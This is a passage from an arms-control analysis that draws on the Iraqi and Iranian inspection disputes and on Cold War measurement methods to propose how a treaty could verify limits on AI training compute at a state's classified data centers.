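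The US Department of Defense's declassified note *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?* reports that Ekéus thought he had no other way to make Iraq comply. Ekéus also argued that the rules benefited UNSCOM, partly by giving it the right to take samples of documents unrelated to weapons. But Iraq then used the rules to delay and limit visits to security bases and ministries. It blocked a team outside Baghdad less than a month after the agreement, according to The Independent.

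The rules were better suited to finding missiles than documents. A helicopter crew would notice a truck carrying a Scud missile, which is about 11 meters long, out of the gate, but not an official burning files in the basement.

### Diplomats at the palaces

Iraq continued to object, telling the Security Council in a 1997 letter (United Nations 1997) that it was right to worry about inspectors entering sites connected with national sovereignty and security. After the crisis over American inspectors that autumn, Iraq declared its presidential sites closed to UNSCOM altogether, and the United States and Britain prepared to bomb the country.

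UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Aziz on 23 February 1998. Iraq again promised unrestricted access, with a special procedure for eight presidential sites, large compounds that together had about 1,000 buildings on some 30 square kilometers. Annan would choose senior diplomats to accompany the inspectors there and a commissioner to lead the group. The diplomats were there to protect Iraq's dignity and could also testify to how each side had behaved. The Security Council endorsed the memorandum in March and threatened the "severest consequences" if Iraq broke it.

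The first visits began on 26 March, a month after the signing, and covered all eight sites in ten days. The inspectors met no obstruction and found almost nothing. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, reported that the Iraqis had clearly emptied the buildings, and that the sites outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had moved things out because they expected an American attack, which was plausible in February 1998 but could also have been an excuse.

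Iraq stopped cooperating with new searches in August and with all of UNSCOM's work at the end of October. It relented in November as American aircraft were about to attack. In December it kept a team out of a Baath Party office in Baghdad after an argument over the rules for sensitive sites. UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not cooperated fully. The inspectors left just before the bombing began on 16 December and did not return for almost four years.

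Resolution 1441, which the Security Council passed unanimously on 8 November 2002, gave inspectors the same access to the presidential sites as to any other, ending the special treatment under the 1998 memorandum. Inspectors could also freeze a site by ordering Iraq to stop all ground and air movement in and around it, so that nobody could change or remove anything. If Iraq interfered, the inspectors had to report it at once and the Council had to meet. A team entered a Baghdad palace without notice on 3 December. Blix told the Council in February 2003 that Iraq had almost always opened sites promptly, but the United States and Britain invaded the next month.

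### What Iraq had hidden

Iraq had concealed a great deal, most of it before the disputes over palaces. In 1991 it declared 48 operational missiles. In March 1992 it admitted hiding 85 more, which it said it had secretly destroyed the previous July. It denied having a biological weapons program until July 1995, and denied putting germs into weapons until August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons industries, had left the country.

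UNSCOM had uncovered the germ program mainly through accounting and interviews. It added up the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had bought and compared them with what Iraq could account for. It also questioned more than 50 Iraqis. The main germ factory, Al Hakam, had posed as an animal feed plant, and letting inspectors in had not been enough to expose it.

After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, had ended its nuclear weapons program the same year and had no stocks of biological weapons. But it also found that Iraq had designed missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had hidden small laboratories run by its intelligence service. American soldiers later came across about 5,000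 old chemical munitions, all made before 1991.

The refusals of 1996 to 1998 were therefore poor evidence of hidden stockpiles. Saddam had other motives, including fear for his own safety, and he told American interrogators after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. But Iraq had lied so often before 1996 that few governments believed it later, when it had less to hide.

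### Parchin

Iran's best-known dispute of this kind was over Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran. Iran let the IAEA visit in January and November 2005. The inspectors took samples at a few buildings they chose and found no nuclear material and nothing unusual.

The IAEA later received information that Iran had built a large steel chamber at Parchin in 2000 for testing explosives, possibly for a nuclear weapon. The chamber was in a building that inspectors had not visited in 2005. When the agency asked to see it in January and February 2012, Iran refused. It argued that Parchin was a conventional military site, that two visits had already settled the matter, and that the two sides first had to agree how to handle all the agency's questions. Satellite images then showed workers demolishing structures nearby, removing soil and laying asphalt. The IAEA complained that the work had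 seriously damaged its ability to learn what had happened there.

In 2015 Iran and the IAEA made a confidential arrangement. That September, Iranian technicians wiped surfaces in the building to collect samples while the IAEA watched by camera. Critics said that Iran was inspecting itself. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, replied that its procedures ensured the samples were authentic. Amano then visited the building and found an empty room with signs of recent renovation.

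The samples contained two particles of uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, too few to show that anyone had worked with uranium there. The IAEA also found that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals. The delay weakened the inspection more than letting Iranians take the swipe samples did, because it gave Iran more than three years to clean and rebuild the site.

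### A 24-day limit

The nuclear deal that Iran signed with six powers in July 2015 set a deadline for such disputes. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at an undeclared place, it first asked Iran for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could ask for access in writing and give its reasons. Iran could then propose another way to settle the concern. The deal allowed

$$14 + 7 + 3 = 24 \text{ days}$$

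from that request. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree. If they failed, a commission of the deal's members had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. The commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so Iran could not block a decision even with Russian and Chinese support. If Iran still refused, any of the other countries could start a process that might restore UN sanctions.

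Opponents of the deal said 24 days would let Iran remove small experiments, especially ones without uranium. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, answered that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to clean up. There is some evidence for this. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Iran had removed the containers by the time inspectors took samples there in February 2019, but the samples still contained uranium.

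The IAEA is not known to have used the 24-day procedure. It relied instead on the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying provisionally. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

### Uranium at undeclared sites

In January 2020 Iran refused the agency access to two of the other places where it might have done nuclear work before 2004. It objected that the agency's questions were based on documents Israeli agents had stolen, and said it did not have to answer a foreign intelligence service's allegations. The IAEA replied that it checked such information independently and had the right to ask about undeclared nuclear material, whatever had prompted the question. Iran agreed to grant access that August, after the agency's Board of Governors called on it to cooperate. Inspectors found uranium traces at both places.

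The traces showed that uranium had been there, but not where it had come from or gone. By June 2024 questions remained about Turquzabad and another site, Varamin, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 had broken its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day.

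### From the 2025 strikes to late 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites until 24 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The IAEA (2025) announced that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November.

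This partial recovery ended for political reasons. UN sanctions returned on 28 September at the request of Britain, France and Germany, and Iran had said it would respond by suspending the Cairo agreement, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. When the Board passed another resolution on 20 November, Iran terminated the agreement the same day.

The next dispute was about a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked for access. Iran answered that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. According to a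 Reuters report of 19 November, there were no major strikes on nuclear sites this time, but the IAEA observed damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy water plant.

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in early June. Later that month, after Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, the IAEA expected inspections to go ahead and was discussing the details, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The fighting resumed within weeks, and Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility over the summer.

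On 9 September the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Inspectors returned to Iran in September, but only to Bushehr. In November the IAEA suggested "incremental steps" toward normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

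The largest gap in the agency's knowledge concerns Iran's uranium enriched up to 60%, whose current location it does not know. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium when the bombing began. That amount contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its rough threshold for one bomb. The agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

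### Iran's argument from war

In September, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA set out the country's legal case in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). Najafi cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that let a state suspend an obligation when it has become impossible to perform or when circumstances have fundamentally changed. The ambassador said that Iran had not suspended anything but could not offer safe access under attack, and that the IAEA itself had pulled out its inspectors for safety reasons.

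This argument is reasonable for a bombed tunnel that might collapse or be attacked again. It is much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the IAEA says the 2025 strikes did not affect. Iran let inspectors back into many of them that autumn, after circumstances had changed. The four Western governments told the Board in November 2026 that nothing technical prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged sites either.

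Iran's fear of helping its attackers is harder to dismiss. It told IAEA members in November that the United States, which sits on the agency's Board, would learn what inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee the United States would not use the information for another attack. The IAEA can keep building plans confidential, but it has to tell the Board whether the uranium is in the tunnels, which may be the most useful fact for a government planning an airstrike.

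At the end of November, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened sites for as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026). Rahman's *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that the suspension was a wartime measure and had nothing to do with secrecy. But a condemnation would not make the tunnels safer to enter, so his demand for one looks more like bargaining than a safety rule.

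The IAEA's strongest argument is that the longer it goes without access, the less it can reconstruct later, because Iran could move or process the uranium in the meantime. Its Board still delayed for 15 months after finding Iran in breach in June 2025. It put off reporting the breach at four later meetings in the hope that Iran would change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

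### Rules for a refusal

The Iraqi and Iranian arrangements gave different answers to four questions that a treaty has to settle before anybody refuses a visit.

| Arrangement | Who decided that a site was sensitive | Delay | What inspectors got instead | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1996 | Iraq, when inspectors arrived | Some, with no firm limit in practice | A watch on the exits and from the air | Report to the Security Council |
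| Iraq, February 1998 | Both sides, in a fixed list of eight | A month before the first visits | Full access, with diplomats present | A threat of the "severest consequences" |
| Iraq, November 2002 | Nobody | None | Not needed | Immediate meeting of the Council |
| Parchin, 2012–2015 | Iran | More than three years | Samples taken by Iranians on camera | Complaints by the IAEA and its Board |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran could object, but a commission decided | 24 days | Whatever the commission accepted | Possible return of UN sanctions |

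A fixed list prevents the host from waiting until inspectors arrive to declare a site sensitive. But the empty palaces suggest that the host can also use the list to decide where to clean up. The 2002 rules gave inspectors the most access, but Iraq accepted them while an invasion force was gathering on its borders. State A would never sign them voluntarily. The 2015 deal is a better model for a treaty between equals because Iran could object to an inspection but didn't have the final say. However, its deadline was designed for uranium, not AI.

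### A closed door at State A

Suppose the rival suspects a forbidden training run at one of State A's six classified sites, which has 10,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors ask to enter. State A refuses, saying that the site supports air defence and that a visit would show the rival how to attack it.

In the 24 days that Iran had, the site could perform about $8.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, enough for eight full runs at the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$. Under a limit of $10^{26}$, the same delay would cover only 8% of a run, so the loss of evidence would matter more than the computing. If State A keeps its training records on encrypted drives, an operator can make them permanently unreadable in seconds by deleting the key. Wiping surfaces with a cloth picked up uranium at Turquzabad, but wiping a server cabinet will not recover deleted records.

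Guarding the gates would not be enough either, because State A could send a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second data link in about 13 minutes. If the treaty made State A slow the link to one megabit per second during a dispute, the transfer would take 93 days, but a compressed copy a quarter of the size would take only 23, just inside the deadline. State A might also need a fast link to run its air defences, in which case inspectors could measure how much data left the site but not see what it was.

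The evidence therefore has to be safe before anyone asks to visit. State A could give the treaty body a digest of the site's training records every day, as in the sealed declarations described earlier, and store encrypted copies of the records, with several custodians holding the keys. The evidence would then survive even if State A deleted the originals. The dispute could follow a much shorter timetable than Iran's.

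| Hours after the request | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | State A slows the data link, stops moving equipment and hands over the latest digest |
| 6 | It admits the inspectors or names the rooms it wants to keep closed |
| 24 | It offers a substitute for each closed room |
| 48 | A panel accepts the substitute or orders another |
| 60 | State A complies, or the treaty treats the visit as refused |

In 60 hours the site could perform about $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, too little to start and finish a run at the MIRI limit, though it could finish one already under way. When State A first declares the site, it should have to list the rooms it may close and the number of chips in each, so that it can't add a room after the request. The panel needs technical experts who can judge within a day whether, for example, a count of the servers would resolve the rival's suspicion. Neither State A nor the rival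 should have a vote on the panel.

The last step matters most, since a state that expects no penalty can ignore the rest. The IAEA's Board waited 15 months to report Iran, and one of State A's sites could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in less than 10. The threats against Iraq, by contrast, were so severe that governments argued over whether to carry them out, and Iraq could test them with small refusals. A milder penalty could take effect without a vote. For example, State A might have to switch off 10,000 H100-equivalents at its open sites, where inspectors can check, and another 10,000 for each month that it keeps the classified site closed. If it then opened the site and inspectors found nothing wrong, it could switch them back on.

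The treaty would also need a rule for war, because the rival might bomb a site and then demand to inspect it. The rule could let State A keep inspectors away from places under attack, but require State A to keep undamaged sites open and continue sending the daily digests. A state that had attacked declared sites could lose its right to request visits, but the treaty body could still request them. But if State A's generals believed the rival was about to attack, they would probably close all six sites and accept the penalty.

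## Measuring compliance without revealing the work measured

State A would have less reason to keep a room closed if its rival could check compliance without sending anyone in. An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as yes or no. American and Russian scientists built such equipment for plutonium from nuclear weapons. Their work followed a simpler check on Soviet missiles. Researchers have since proposed similar methods for AI chips.

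### One warhead or three

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometers put it outside the treaty. The two had similar first stages, and the SS-25 traveled in a sealed canister on its launch vehicle. When the Soviet Union said it would turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. They could measure a difference in the warheads, since an SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one.

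Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of a missile canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used this to check Soviet missiles. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings of both types of missile at two Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. At a converted base, inspectors then measured each canister from the outside. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. Such a wide margin was workable because three warheads emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one.

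The detector counted warheads, but the treaty banned a type of missile, so an SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have passed. As a partial safeguard, inspectors could pick one canister at random after the measurements and have it opened, whatever the readings. If one of the nine canisters at a base hid an SS-20, they would have had an 11% chance of finding it.

*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of a weapon. The two countries later approved the same detectors for START and for New START's checks on non-nuclear objects, according to Sandia Lab News. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* says that START inspectors first had to give the host one of nearly every item in the detector sets, which the host could buy or examine.

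### Plutonium behind a barrier

American inspectors could see the neutron readings from an SS-25 because these revealed little about the warhead's design. A detailed measurement of its plutonium would have revealed much more. This became a problem after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia had surplus plutonium still in secret forms, such as warhead parts. In 1996 they and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to monitor this material permanently. The NPT also required secrecy, because it forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make nuclear weapons.

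Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, explains how the three parties decided what to check. Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project. The most ambitious option was to follow warheads from the moment crews removed them from missiles. The parties chose to accept secret objects containing plutonium without proving that they came from warheads. Their experts looked for a measurement that would give away nothing secret even if inspectors saw all the data, but found none. They therefore put sensitive instruments behind a barrier and let inspectors learn the answers to three questions:

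1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Does the plutonium contain less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as weapons material does?
3. Is there more plutonium than a minimum set for that facility?

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a machine for checking classified plutonium. A gamma-ray detector identifies the plutonium and measures the ratio of two of its isotopes, and a neutron counter helps determine the mass. A computer compares the results with the agreed limits and shows only "yes" or "no". If the minimum were 500 grams, an inspector who saw "yes" would not know whether the container held 600 grams or four kilograms.

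The rest of the design keeps the measurements inside. The operator's only controls are switches that select a type of measurement. The computer has no hard drive and holds secret data in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Shielding blocks electromagnetic signals in both directions. If anyone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

### Who examines the machine last

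A barrier that hides secrets from the inspector can also hide cheating by the host, who might rig the machine to show "yes" every time. The host, in turn, has to be sure that the inspector's government has not added a hidden transmitter. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Either check is fairly easy alone, but doing both is difficult because whoever examines the machine last could alter it, so both sides want to go last.

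Their solution is for the two sides to design the machine together and make several identical copies. The host examines all of them. The inspectors then choose one at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home and test as they like. If the host rigged five of ten copies and the inspectors dismantled one, there would be a 28% chance that they measured with a rigged copy and dismantled an unrigged one. If they dismantled three, the host's best chance of cheating undetected would be 13%, from rigging two.

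The inspectors also want to test the machine on plutonium whose properties they know, but they can't independently check a sample in a secret shape, and an ordinary sample may behave quite differently. The host would also know when a test was under way. Langner and colleagues' design therefore gives the measuring equipment no signal that distinguishes a secret measurement from an open test. Secrecy also makes repairs harder. American scientists who demonstrated two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000, spent a long time tracing faults that appeared only when the barrier was on and no diagnostic data could come out.

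### A working prototype without a treaty

By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost agreed on a model text. It was stricter than the voluntary offers described earlier, because a state could not withdraw material whenever it liked. But the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested, and a separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had already drawn attention away. In September 2002 the three parties declared the study complete. The two governments promised further talks on a three-way arrangement, but those talks never took place.

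The parties' experts reported that no technical problem stood in the way. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) lists three questions that were still open: how the IAEA could trust equipment after American or Russian specialists had examined it by undisclosed methods, who would pay (one unofficial estimate was only $10 million a year), and when monitoring could end. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have settled all three with more time, so the main obstacles seem to have been political rather than technical. American and Russian laboratories kept working and demonstrated a joint prototype in 2009, seven years after their governments had stopped. Mayhew advises doing the technical work before politicians are ready, because their interest may fade before work begun from nothing could be finished.

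### Applying the idea to AI chips

The agreed question for State A's classified sites might be whether any training run exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide such a question into four claims: that State A has described its computing truthfully, that the work it described follows the rules, that its known data centers ran no other large jobs, and that it has no hidden data centers. The instruments below can test the first three.

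State A records the code, data and results of each job and gives the rival a digest of each record, as in a sealed declaration. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that State A then send the encrypted records to a neutral data center that the two sides build and guard together. Software there checks the records against the digests, runs the agreed tests and reports the result.

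The trusted facility checks the records by repeating random parts of the work and comparing the results. Suppose State A trains a model for 48 days on its 60,000 classified H100-equivalents, saves a snapshot every hour, and falsifies 5% of the hourly records. If the facility repeats 60 randomly chosen hours, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has a false record. But a facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 days to repeat them. Repeating 60 single minutes would take only two and a half days, but State A would have to save a snapshot every minute, which would require about 69,000 terabytes of storage for a one-terabyte model.

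Even then, State A might pass the comparison with invented records of work it never did, and tests for such fakes are incomplete. Both sides must also be able to trust the facility, as with the plutonium machine. In Baker and colleagues' version, the rival supplies and runs the computers, while State A controls the space around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

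#### Watching the cables and the power

Accurate records could still omit a second job. Network recorders can help detect one by sampling the data that passes between chips or servers for comparison with the declared work. Harack and colleagues propose keeping the full data with State A and sending the rival only digests. Recording every link between chips would be impractical, so they would put the recorders at the boundaries of groups of chips.

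A network limit could reveal even less. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of chips, such as 128, fast internal links but an outside link that is only fast enough to answer users' questions and too slow to join a larger training run efficiently. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the code. At the 40% utilization assumed throughout, 128 H100s would need 62 years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP but 226 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$, so this method suits the higher threshold much better.

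Power meters offer another check, because a declared job that uses too much electricity or takes too long may be cover for undeclared work. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents reports a 90-day job at 30% of peak speed, and experts think 40% was possible. The programmers may have been careless, or State A may have finished in 68 days and spent the other 22 on about $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of secret training. That would be enough for seven runs at the MIRI limit but only 8% of a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

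Meters can also leak secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal data that a chip is processing, even if the chip encrypts it. Averages over longer periods avoid this but give the rival less information for checking compliance.

#### Reports from the chip itself

Some AI chips already have security features that could produce reports for a treaty. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. With both, a chip could sign a certificate confirming which code and data produced a model. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined. The pilot showed that the method can work between cooperating organizations, but a treaty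 would have to rely on it in a building controlled by a state that might want to cheat.

The security record of these features is discouraging. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. NVIDIA did not design the version on its H100 generation to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A hardware flaw may be impossible to repair. Replacing 60,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost State A $1.8 billion, and the two sides might still not agree on a supplier.

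The table compares the methods as they stood in mid-2025, when Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues published their studies.

| Method | What leaves State A's site | Main assumption | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records of declared work | Digests, then encrypted records | State A records all its large jobs | Digests are routine; a system covering whole data centers needs development |
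| Re-running samples | Encrypted records; the rival gets the result | Both sides trust the facility, and tests can spot fakes | Facilities still to be built; tests incomplete |
| Network recorders | Digests or sampled traffic for confidential analysis | They cover the important links and can read the traffic | Simple versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters | Power readings for confidential analysis | Experts can predict an honest job's speed and power use | Meters are simple; the analysis is unsolved |
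| Reports from chips | Signed certificates | The owner can't steal the chip's signing key or alter its software | Partly on sale, but probably not secure against a state |

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing. They judge that governments could not check compliance with detailed rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think separate devices such as network recorders might take only months to design and install. Baker and colleagues also see a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but give no date.

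### Classified sites and weapons

Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may regulate even those uses in detail. Their general scheme is therefore meant to work for State A's six classified sites. For a military that won't reveal where its computers are, they suggest research on data centers in containers. Inspectors could examine a container and fit it with monitoring equipment before the military moved it to an undisclosed place.

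The monitoring equipment might still reveal the container's location. If a sensor records the exact time of a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse, the rival can estimate how far the signal traveled. Harack and colleagues would keep such readings inside the confidential system and check that the analysis software could not use them to find the container.

Baker and colleagues treat military AI more briefly, as one of many subjects a treaty might regulate. A treaty could, for example, limit the use of weapons data in training large models. They caution that a small model may be enough for a narrow military task, but their methods are for work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

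Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at an American national laboratory, are more doubtful in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They use the SS-20 check as their example of good verification because experts could compare a physical measurement with an objective standard. They argue that AI has no equivalent that can detect a harmful outcome before it happens, and that methods for studying a model's inner workings are not yet conclusive. They call for research and do not test a new device.

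A treaty that limits the size of training runs can use physical evidence such as chips, time and electricity. Fujimoto and Benz ask what a military system will do in a crisis, which no physical measurement comparable to a neutron count can show. Because these are different problems, there is less of a contradiction than there seems to be.

### Rules for asking the question

The treaty should specify the exact question and how often the rival may ask it. A single yes-or-no answer reveals little about a secret run, but a series can reveal its size quite precisely. Suppose the rival knows that a run used between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, and may ask whether the run exceeded any figure the rival chooses. By halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale each time, the rival could learn the run's size to within about 4% in seven questions. The treaty itself should therefore set the compute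 threshold, and the rival should not be able to test the same run against a different one.

Secret tests raise a similar problem. If the rival shows State A its test of a model's abilities in advance, State A can prepare the model to pass. If the test stays secret, the rival might use it to ask whether the model has read messages from a particular embassy, and State A's intelligence service would not want to give even a one-word answer. A jointly appointed panel could review the questions, though its members would then know the rival's test.

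The treaty also needs a procedure for failed checks, because instruments can malfunction. If State A complied and each of its 40 sites were checked monthly, a 1% accidental failure rate would produce about five false alarms a year. INF inspectors could settle a bad reading by looking inside the canister. State A could first repeat the check with a second copy of the instrument. If that check also failed, the options Baker and colleagues list include asking for an explanation, making a more intrusive check and pausing the chips.

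Harack and colleagues propose a way to press the host, State A, to cooperate with checks. State A's hardware would lock each finished model with two keys, one from each side, and the rival would hand over its key only after the checks, so State A would want them to go smoothly. But the rival could delay a military model by inventing doubts, and if the treaty collapsed before the rival handed over its key, State A would have to train the model again. Most armed forces would probably refuse this arrangement unless a neutral body held the second key.

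### What the instruments miss

An instrument can check only the machines it is attached to. If State A trains a forbidden model at a seventh classified site with no instruments, the other six can still pass every test without any falsified results. To detect the violation, the rival would need to track chips or find the building by the methods described earlier.

Small jobs inside a declared site are also hard to detect, because their power use is smaller than the meters' margin of error. A model that took months to train on thousands of chips may need only a few to run, so State A could use a forbidden model at a monitored site without the meters detecting it. Network recorders or reports from the chips might detect it, but only if they covered almost everything the chips did.

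A measurement also cannot show what State A intends to do with a permitted model. A ban based on purpose has the same problem with the army's general-purpose model. Software could search the records for attack commands and report whether it found any, but the result would not show what commands the model will be given later.

Once the army copies the model into a drone, the data center's instruments can no longer track it. Harack and colleagues expect that detailed rules for AI in weapons would be hard to check even after five years of serious work, partly because few armies would let a rival attach a monitoring device to a weapon they might use against that rival.
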